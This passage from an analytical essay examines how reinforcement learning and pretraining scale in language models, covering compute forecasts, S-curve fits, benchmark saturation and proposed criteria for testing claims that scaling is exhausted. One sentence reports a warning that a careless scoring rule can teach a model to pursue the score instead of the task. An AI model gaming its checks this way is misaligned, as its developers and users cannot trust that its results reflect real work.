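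The table doesn't separate reinforcement learning from answering time, because o1 had more of both than GPT-4o. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord tried to separate their effects for the first reasoning models. According to Ord, reinforcement learning made a model only modestly better at a given answer length, but it also enabled the model to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, which brought most of the gain. The developer pays for reinforcement learning once, and Ord puts the first round at about 1 percent of the cost of training. Reasoning that is 30 times as long, however, makes every such answer about 30 times as expensive.

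### When reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining

A training stage that uses 1 percent of the total compute can grow very fast for a while. In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025), Josh You estimated how long that might last. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute. At that pace, he argued, reinforcement learning would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

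The starting point was uncertain because OpenAI hadn't published it. You collected estimates for three other models:

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 | About 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 | Under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 | Under 0.01% |

Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on reasoning written by other models, including R1 and o3-mini, so their small totals are weaker evidence than R1's of what it takes to advance the frontier. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions.

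If R1 is the starting point and the largest runs used 10^26 FLOP, the gap was a factor of about 170. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months and the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, the gap would close in about 11 months, or around the end of 2025. It would close in 8 months if reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every three months, and in 15 if it grew tenfold every five. An error of a factor of ten in the starting point would move the date by only about five months.

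xAI got there sooner. According to Ord, a chart the company showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that it had spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. In October he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably close. Anthropic later disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which also fits You's forecast. If that figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, those models used at most about 170 times R1's reinforcement-learning compute. Growth of tenfold every four months would have reached that level by the autumn of 2025, so the rapid growth must have slowed by then or started later.

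Josh You added that progress in reasoning models might slow as well, but there is little sign of this. The record on Epoch AI's index rose by 4.4 points in the four months between o1's full release and o3, or about 13 points a year. From o3 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it rose at about 12 points a year, and the difference is well within the uncertainty. Anthropic's progress then sped up. He had allowed that reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed, because he thought better data and algorithms might account for most of the gains so far.

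His argument is about the supply of an input. Any stage that starts small and grows faster than the total has to slow down once it makes up most of the total, whether or not more of it would still help. The slowdown would not be evidence of saturation, because the stage would still grow fourfold a year, as pretraining compute did when people regarded it as a great success.

### Ord's exchange rate between the axes

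Ord asked how much each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would improve performance. His main evidence was the pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, one for reinforcement learning and one for answering-time compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out from the logarithmic spacing that each chart covered about a 100-fold increase in compute.

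On the answering-time chart, a hundredfold increase in compute raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points per tenfold increase. On the training chart, a hundredfold increase raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. The same gain therefore took about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute. At that rate, 10 times as much reinforcement learning would raise accuracy about as much as 3 times as much answering-time compute, and 10,000 times as much would raise it about as much as 100 times.

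OpenAI's chart for o3 extended the training curve. Accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent as training compute increased by a factor of 10,000. That is 15.5 points per factor of ten, close to the earlier slope. The trend also held between finished models. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 should have improved scores as much as using about 3 times as many tokens, and o1 did need about 3 times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. Ord found a similar ratio between o3 and GPT-5, which he takes to be consistent with a further tenfold increase, but that pair is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

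To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that increasing training compute a hundredfold improves performance about as much as increasing answering-time compute a thousandfold. Each GPT generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answering-time compute for the same gain, so by this reasoning, a jump of one GPT generation would take six factors of ten, or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

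Ord attributes the poor rate partly to how little the model learns from each attempt, the subject of another of his essays, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI). A model learns from every token of text in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

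The early gains were nevertheless a bargain, as the arithmetic of total cost shows. If pretraining costs 1 unit, then:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Rise in the total from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Going from the first row to the second adds 9 percent to the cost of training and saves about two-thirds of the tokens in every answer. Going from the third row to the fourth brings the same improvement but makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might be affordable, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A further millionfold increase from Grok 4 would require replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centers the size of the one it was trained in.

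The table's logic is sound, and it puts a compute figure on You's catch-up phase. The millionfold figure is much less certain because it depends on one company's curves for one mathematics contest, and on an exchange rate Jones measured in programs playing the board game Hex. Errors in the slopes also become errors in the exponent. If reinforcement learning is two-thirds as effective per factor of ten as answering time instead of half, and a hundredfold increase in training is worth 300 times the answering-time compute instead of 1,000, then a GPT-sized jump takes a 5,000-fold increase instead of a millionfold one. That would still be very expensive, but algorithmic progress could make it achievable over some years.

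Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that the returns to reinforcement learning might be higher than he thinks. It also estimates that the answering-time cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, although small models trained on the output of larger ones may look better on benchmarks than they are. If that pace holds, falling prices would offset a 30-fold increase in reasoning length in one and a half to two years. Ord's point about recurring costs would then matter most at the frontier, where users always want the newest capabilities and pay for them before they get cheaper.

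Base models at both OpenAI and Anthropic improved in 2026, contradicting the essay's assumption that pretraining had stalled. Ord had concluded from that assumption that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, with longer answers as the only remaining option. His estimate of the slope is still untested, because no leading company has published its reinforcement-learning compute since the essay appeared.

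### S-shaped curves and their ceilings

Ord noted that the straight lines in OpenAI's charts were presumably the middle part of a larger S-curve. In the same month, Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves directly:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of answers a model gets right after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point, so B and C_mid together describe efficiency. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, stresses that people often confuse raising the ceiling with reaching it sooner.

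Two invented recipes show why this matters. Both start at 20 percent and have B = 1. Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 60 percent and reaches half its gain at 10,000 GPU-hours. Recipe 2 has a ceiling of 70 percent but needs 30,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 58.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 68.5% |

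A developer who stopped at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe for a long run. A developer who used only Recipe 1 would gain 3 points from the last tenfold increase in compute and might announce that reinforcement learning was exhausted, although Recipe 2 would gain 10 points from the same increase.

The experiments behind the real curves took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a very large amount for published research. Every 100 training steps, Khatri and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They started each fit at about 1,500 GPU-hours and chose an S-curve because it gave much more stable results than a power law. They used their findings to assemble a recipe called ScaleRL. In the longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the results up to 100,000.

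This successful prediction gives reinforcement learning something like the forecasting tool that pretraining has had since 2020, but it covered only a doubling of compute. A run of 100,000 GPU-hours is also modest by commercial standards, at roughly 10^23 FLOP on chips like the H100, or about a sixth of the estimate for R1. The held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the predicted ceiling may not apply to other kinds.

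The ceiling and the efficiency also depend on the base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a comparison between the 8-billion-parameter model and a much larger one with 16 "experts", only some of which are active for any token. The larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, then surpassed it. A developer whose small model has stopped improving may need a larger base model more than a new training method.

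### Can a curve reveal a ceiling in advance?

A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler formula that several other groups had used that year:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin × log(C/C_ref)

In this formula, multiplying compute by the same factor always adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, and B_lin is the slope. Both formulas accounted on average for more than 99 percent of the variation in the measured results. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in programming and planning, where training is noisier. The study also found that the plateau usually appears late, at far more compute than most groups can afford.

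The two formulas are hard to tell apart because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Recipe 1 above rises from 29.2 percent at 3,000 GPU-hours to 50.0 percent at 30,000, and a straight line through those two points is within 0.2 percentage points of the curve at 10,000. At 60,000 GPU-hours, the S-curve gives 54.3 percent and the straight line gives 56.2. At 300,000, they give 58.7 and 70.8. So correctly predicting the result of doubling compute hardly tests whether a ceiling exists, while a tenfold extension could easily settle it.

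The straight line can't continue forever either, since no model can get more than 100 percent right. But that limit comes from the test, and harder problems would remove it. Khatri and colleagues' ceiling is more informative when a run's accuracy has begun to level off toward it well below 100 percent. Even then, the ceiling describes one recipe with one base model and one set of problems. The problems may have become too easy to teach the model anything, and the reinforcement learning method could still be fine.

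Josh You raised the possibility that suitable problems would run short, much as text might. Training needs an enormous variety of problems with answers that a program can check, and nobody knows how far the skills transfer to work that is hard to check. By late 2026 Anthropic was running thousands of training environments, or sets of tasks with their own scoring rules. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a careless scoring rule in even one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. A curve can therefore also be too optimistic if the model has learned to pass the checks without doing the work.

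To establish a ceiling for the axis itself, someone would have to show that performance flattens under several good recipes, with a strong base model and a fresh supply of problems at the right difficulty. No published experiment comes close. You's forecast describes how fast the input can grow, Ord's describes what it costs, and the ceilings Khatri and colleagues fitted apply to particular training runs far smaller than commercial ones.

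### Gains from better base models

The results of 2026 are harder to interpret than those of 2024 and 2025 because base models began to improve too. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February as it had before. OpenAI's reinforcement learning improved over the same period, so either change could explain a new model's better results. The two may also reinforce each other, because a better base model solves hard problems more often, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from.

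Anthropic's 2026 models provide some evidence that training after pretraining still produced gains. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August, AECI rose from 169.9 to 174.6, while the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248. We can make a reasonable estimate of how much the lower loss contributed by comparing Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which went through later training in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss was 0.006 lower than Opus 5.5's, and it scored 2 points higher. At that rate, the better base model accounts for less than 1 of the 4.7 points that Fable 5.1 gained. A steeper rate, taken from Anthropic's internal models of August and November, gives about 1.6 points, but it probably overstates the effect because those models' later training also differed.

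So at least 3 points in two months seem to have come from something other than a lower loss. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but the differences are small and the scores uncertain. Anthropic also tested each model in its best configuration, which may have included longer reasoning, and it hasn't published how much reinforcement-learning compute each model received. The gain therefore shows that work on later training was still improving the models, but not how much a tenfold increase in compute would improve them.

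Claude Mythos Preview is evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, compares this unusually large model with Anthropic's earlier trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a smaller model from the same spring, was only 1 point above it, within the usual error. If both had similar later training, most of the jump came from the larger base model. The comparison would be less reliable if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on text generated by Mythos.

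The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's recent acceleration. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled their rate of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning explains OpenAI's acceleration, it might also explain Anthropic's, just later. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI in research.

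Kaplan's figures give nostalgebraist some support. On unchanged base models, OpenAI gained about 24 AECI points a year between GPT-4o and o3, while Anthropic gained about 16 a year between the first and last of its three Sonnets. That fits with Anthropic being slower to expand reinforcement learning. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. The late-arrival explanation therefore requires Anthropic to have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making total compute grow much faster. That is possible, and it would make the acceleration temporary, because Anthropic would eventually have little pretraining compute left to move.

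## Stating a claim of exhaustion so that it can be checked

By December 2026, eleven claims about limits to scaling had fared as follows:

| Claim | Date | Axis named? | Yardstick | Deadline | Did the input rise? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models may peak near 10^24 FLOP (Kaplan and colleagues) | 2020 | Yes, compute | Loss | None, but a compute level | Yes, about 20-fold past that level | Wrong |
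| Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus) | March 2022 | Partly, model size | Four qualities, no measure | None | Compute yes, size unpublished | Reasoning improved, truthfulness disputed |
| High-quality text will run out (Villalobos and colleagues) | November 2022 | Yes, text | Tokens | 2024 (median) | Yes | Training continued on other text |
| Giant models are over (Altman) | April 2023 | Yes, parameters | None | None | Little, by choice | Compute kept rising |
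| Pretraining has plateaued (Sutskever, press reports) | November 2024 | Yes, pretraining | None published | None | About tenfold, once (GPT-4.5) | Broad version wrong, narrow version open |
| Reinforcement learning compute will soon grow only as fast as total compute (You) | May 2025 | Yes | FLOP | About a year | Yes | Fits later figures, unconfirmed |
| GPT-5 shows that progress is stalling (various) | August 2025 | No | One release | None | No, less compute than GPT-4.5 | Capability index stayed on trend |
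| Cheap scaling of reinforcement learning is nearly over (Ord) | October 2025 | Yes | Contest points per tenfold increase | None | Unknown | Untested |
| Something important is missing (Sutskever) | November 2025 | No, whole paradigm | None | None | Not by the hundredfold he discussed | Untested |
| Scaling laws are broken (Hooker) | February 2026 | Partly, model size | Pairs of models | One year, for model size only | Unknown | Losses kept falling |
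| Scaling is running into data and compute limits (AI100 panel) | November 2026 | Yes, both | None | None | Too early | Too early |

None of these claims combined an axis, a measure of progress, a deadline and a shortfall that would count as failure. Three had dates, but only for the amount of an input: how long text would last, how fast reinforcement learning compute could grow, and whether anyone would build a model four times larger. Nobody set a deadline for a claim about returns, meaning how much improvement a developer still gets from adding more of an input. Outsiders also found it very hard to tell whether anyone had increased the input at all.

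The claims differ most in how easily a later result could contradict them. Kaplan and colleagues tied their conjecture to a specific compute level, and GPT-4 passed that level and kept improving, so their conjecture most clearly failed. It deserves credit for being specific enough to fail, while Sutskever's claim that something is missing has survived partly because it is too vague to contradict. Among the claims about returns, Ord's is the most exact because he gave a slope, which any company with the data could check.

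### Seven criteria

A claim that an axis is saturated can be checked if it meets the seven criteria below. Several of the criteria have precedents in published work, but the numerical thresholds are new proposals that people with better data may want to change.

1. Name the axis and everything held fixed. Kaplan and colleagues attached this condition to their own curves in 2020, but the list should include the training recipe as well as model size and data. Kim and colleagues found that on a fixed dataset, more parameters and more passes led to overfitting, as if scaling had reached its end. When they made weight decay 30 times stronger than usual, the loss fell steadily again as the models grew. "Larger models no longer help on this dataset" was true of the usual recipe and false of the new one. The bottleneck matters too. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language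 Models*, derives a formula in which the scarcer of data and model capacity sets the reducible loss by itself, so that raising the other brings almost nothing.

2. Choose a yardstick with headroom. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a way to measure whether a benchmark can still separate the best models. A simpler rule, proposed here without a source, is that both the starting score and the predicted score should lie between 20 and 80 percent of the highest reachable score. An index such as Epoch AI's helps with the choice, because a developer can see from it which benchmarks already lie below a model's level, as the online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

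3. Fit the reference curve beforehand and publish it with its range. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked researchers to register the abilities they expect before an experiment, and this extends their idea to numbers. The range has to be narrow enough for a result to fall outside it. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, predicts models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from their scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The 95 percent interval is 16.2 points either way. For a programming score of 80, the prediction is 87.4, and the interval runs from 71.2 to an impossible 103.6. Five later models all fell within their intervals, but almost any good model would have.

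4. Require a tenfold increase in the input, and otherwise record the verdict "untested". The factor of ten is a proposal. From o1 to o3, OpenAI used ten times the reinforcement learning compute and gained 6.5 points on AECI. At that rate a doubling would bring about 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from measurement error. The increase should be in physical compute. In its first system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI mentioned a more than tenfold improvement in "computational efficiency" over GPT-4, then removed the line, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*. A reader could easily mistake that for ten times the compute.

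5. Set the shortfall that counts. The proposal is less than half the predicted gain, by a margin larger than the measurement error. This is a strict rule. With the compute exponent of 0.175 that follows from the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute removes 33 percent of the reducible loss. If the exponent suddenly halved, the same increase would remove 18 percent, or 55 percent of the expected gain, and that would still not count as saturation. Someone who cares about milder slowdowns can set the bar at three-quarters, but will need more precise measurements.

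6. Require a second developer, or at least a second independent run. OpenAI's losses were nearly flat for three years, and only Anthropic's figures revealed that this was not a general property of pretraining. Two runs on the same base model with the same training problems share their flaws, so they should count as one.

7. Fix a deadline and the result that would withdraw the claim. Marcus and Brundage did this in their bet. Optimistic forecasts need it as much as pessimistic ones. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes that he doesn't know which capabilities these will be. Almost any impressive result would confirm that forecast, and no particular result would refute it.

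If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the companies' silence neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

### When a whole paradigm is finished

Whether a paradigm is dead needs a separate test from whether a scaling axis is exhausted, because phrase-based translation ended while its returns were still good, and silicon chips remained in use after clock speeds stopped rising. Large neural networks trained to predict data could turn out to be a dead paradigm in two ways.

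One such claim is that AI models have stopped improving on every axis. For it to hold, every known axis would have to be judged "saturated", and for a stated period no new axis could bring the yardstick back within the range of its reference curve. Two years is a reasonable period. Eighteen months passed between GPT-4 and o1, during which OpenAI's base models hardly improved and the company released no model that used the newer axes. Anyone who had allowed only twelve months would have declared exhaustion six months too early. A single precedent is weak evidence for choosing two years, but it does rule out a much shorter period.

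The other is that a rival method does better with the same total compute. That total has to include both training and answering, since a system that takes little compute to train may take a lot to use. The comparison also needs at least two budgets. In Koehn and Knowles' translation experiments, the winner depended on the amount of training text, so a test at one size could have favored either method. The case for exhaustion is much stronger if the rival's lead grows with the budget.

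Both sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a rival. Suppose they define the present paradigm as large networks that learn to predict data and then go through further training, together with any tools they can call. The paradigm then includes a language model that uses a proof checker. It also includes a network with a new architecture that learns in the same way, so replacing the Transformer with such a network would not end the paradigm. A system that learned mainly by some other method, or that reasoned with explicit rules and used a neural network only to read its input, would be a rival. Marcus would probably define the paradigm differently, which is fine if he does so before the result is known.

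### Benchmarks that stop registering progress

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. They use "saturation" for the benchmark, not for the axis. A benchmark is saturated when the best models are statistically alike and their scores are close to the highest reachable one. For most benchmarks they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test with n questions:

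SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

S = exp( −[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]² )

SE estimates how much the difference between two scores could vary by chance. The index S is close to 1 when the top five scores differ only within that chance variation and close to 0 when they are well apart. An S of 0.7 or more counts as high.

The first formula uses the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. Take a test of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 88. The formula gives an S of about 0.82, which is high. With n itself in place of its square root, S is practically zero, and a two-point difference on 10,000 questions is indeed real by ordinary statistical standards. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the ranking from least to most saturated barely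 changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29.

The study's advice on choosing a benchmark is still useful. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, with 55 percent of those over five years old in the high saturation categories against 43 percent of those under two, though this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Larger tests also did better, but partly because of the formula used to measure saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so a developer who wants to prevent leaks should still keep the test private.

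Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation", rather than "saturation", for a benchmark on which the best models score about the same but well below the ceiling. This pattern would support a claim of exhaustion if it came from a real limit of the models, but it can also come from noise or faulty questions. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. The index S can't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

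A ceiling can also belong to the task. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. If the output carries 10 bits of uncertainty and the prompt removes 7 of them, R* is 0.7, and no amount of scaling can raise it. More context, such as a document the model can look up, can close some of the gap, and the rest is a matter of taste. When Majumdar applied Akhtar and colleagues' index to different kinds of task, top scores were nearly perfect on the saturated mathematics benchmarks but bunched well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. That fits the theory, but it would also fit if today's models were bad at writing or if the graders were inconsistent. A claim of exhaustion that rests on writing scores therefore has to include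 an estimate of the highest reachable score, for instance from how often expert judges agree.

Two benchmarks can give opposite impressions at the same time. In Amin's data, which end in March 2026, the five best programming models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, suggests switching to problems that nobody has solved yet. Such problems leave plenty of room for improvement. But because their difficulty is unknown, a count of solved problems can show that progress continues without providing a consistent unit for a reference curve.

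### Scores that only rank models

Some popular scores measure a model only against other models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and the site turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The expected share of votes for model A over model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64 percent of the votes. Only the difference counts, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing.

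A rising top rating therefore shows that new models beat old ones, and a stable gap between the leaders shows only that they are improving together. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted these ratings from release dates, then predicted benchmark scores from the ratings. Ratings can work for a forecast over a year or two, as long as the pool of models and voters stays similar, but they make a poor reference curve for a claim of exhaustion. Old models with frozen ratings could serve as anchors for a while, but eventually they would lose nearly every vote. A model 1,000 points ahead of an anchor should win 99.7 percent of the time and one 1,200 points ahead 99.9 percent, so users would have to cast thousands of votes to show which of the two newer models is better.

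Capability indexes such as Epoch AI's avoid most of this because their benchmarks contain fixed questions. But scores from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a related note titled *Epoch AI*. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and few results connect the two sets. An index also estimates all its scores together, so adding benchmarks can shift the scores of old models. Anyone making a claim should therefore use one version of an index and keep its list of benchmarks fixed.

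### Uncertain floors and bending curves

Pachocki warns that progress in loss will appear to slow as models approach the loss floor, while each small gain will bring a larger increase in intelligence. He may be right, but people could use this argument to excuse any flattening of the loss curve unless they fix the range of possible floors beforehand.

An invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute has lowered the loss from 0.80 to 0.76. By the same reasoning as for GPT-4.5, the next tenfold increase should lower it by

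0.04 × (0.76 − E) / (0.80 − E)

where E is the floor. With a floor of 0.50 the predicted gain is 0.035, and with a floor of 0.70 it is 0.024. If the actual gain is 0.015, that is less than half the prediction in one case and well over half in the other. Someone who claims saturation should therefore state the lowest and highest floor they consider possible, and accept the verdict only if it is the same at both ends. In this example the test would be undecided.

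The curve may also change slope. Caballero and colleagues' *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the single power law with several that join at smooth breaks. Measurements taken well before a break contain almost no information about its location or sharpness. The usual error range around a fitted line doesn't cover this possibility, because it is calculated as if the line continues. Breaks can also be improvements. The line that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's losses before February 2026 extrapolates to a loss of about 0.85 for November, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761.

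That line plots loss against time, but testing a claim about compute requires a curve of loss against compute, with the same training recipe used throughout. Even on that curve, a break shows only that the slope has changed for that recipe, so a claim of saturation should no longer stand once developers adopt a new one.

Benchmark scores are even harder to predict. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and writes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Scores on particular tasks follow loss less reliably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites Lourie and colleagues (2025), among others, for evidence that these scores can be noisy and only weakly tied to loss.

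Zhang and colleagues ask what benchmark score, rather than what loss, a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after all further training. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, nearly all with openly published parameters. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed, and they fitted an S-shaped curve to these scores. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve is at 83 percent for following instructions and 54 percent for hard contest mathematics. They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, too many newer models exceeded the curve, so the best score for the same compute was still rising.

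This is close to what a test of exhaustion needs, and its use of later data is a strength. But Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so these comparisons don't show how well the curve predicts the effect of ten times more compute. The check is also fairly lenient, since a constant that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

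In one of their side results, base models with more compute often scored lower than those with less, but the best scores after further training rose much more consistently with compute. A disappointing benchmark result from a base model is therefore weak evidence that pretraining has stopped improving models.

### Plateaus that developers choose

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before its next pretraining run is a small example. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the start moved from November to January and that no incident prompted this. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

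A six-week delay would be hard to see on a chart, because it is worth roughly 0.005 in loss at the recent pace of Anthropic's internal models. Longer pauses or shared limits would be far more visible. Pachocki set no first value or date for the limits he proposed, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants US legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

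Under a limit on loss, the chart would go flat at the permitted value. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that researchers might keep finding better training methods, which companies would store up unused. If the limit were relaxed or a company broke it, the loss could drop quickly to near its old trend. Someone unaware of the limit would see a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement, and would probably conclude that a breakthrough had revived a saturated axis.

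Capabilities would probably keep rising during such a plateau. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. The result would look much like OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, when its models improved while their loss stayed flat.

Companies normally want to report a low loss, but under a limit they would have a reason to report a high one, so the reported loss might not be genuine. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in the test text. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but subtler versions may exist.

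If a claim of exhaustion requires a tenfold increase in the input, a simple pause in scaling leaves the claim "untested". That requirement is not enough when there is a limit on how low the loss may go. A company could use ten times the compute to train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, and stop at the same permitted loss. This would look like exhaustion, so the claim should also require that the developer was trying to lower the loss and was free to do so.

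Outsiders have little means of checking this. The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the postponed run's original start date or will see the new one. It concedes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October 26 stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but a filing won't show how much compute a run used.

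An auditor with inside access could certify that compute had risen at least tenfold and that no limit had held the run back, without publishing the amount of compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published under similar terms. Anthropic could remove confidential details, but METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed, and it published its main conclusions freely.

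### A claim about reinforcement learning for 2027

One claim that meets all the criteria is that by December 31, 2027, two developers will have found that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings less than half the gain they had predicted from their own smaller runs. The scores below are invented, but the amounts of compute are realistic.

| Reinforcement learning compute (FLOP) | Score |
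|---|---|
| 10^22 | 22% |
| 10^23 | 31% |
| 10^24 | 42% |
| 10^25 | 54% (predicted) |

The axis is the compute used for reinforcement learning, including the compute the model uses to write its attempts. Each developer keeps the base model, training method, tools and average answer length the same in all four runs. Answer length is fixed because longer answers are a separate axis, and Ord attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to them. The training problems may change, and developers should replace any that the model solves more than 90 percent or less than 10 percent of the time, since it learns little from those.

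To measure the predicted gain, the developers need 4,000 new problems in mathematics, programming and science, with answers that a program can check. The AIME contest that OpenAI used for o1 would no longer work, because o3 already scored 88 percent on it. With 1,000 problems, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of 3.1 points either way, about a quarter of the predicted gain, and using 4,000 problems reduces the margin to 1.5 points.

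The reference curve is a straight line through the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. Log-odds correct for percentages bunching up near 0 and 100. The three small runs have log-odds of −1.27, −0.80 and −0.32, so each tenfold increase adds about 0.47. On this line, another tenfold increase gives 0.15, or 54 percent of problems solved.

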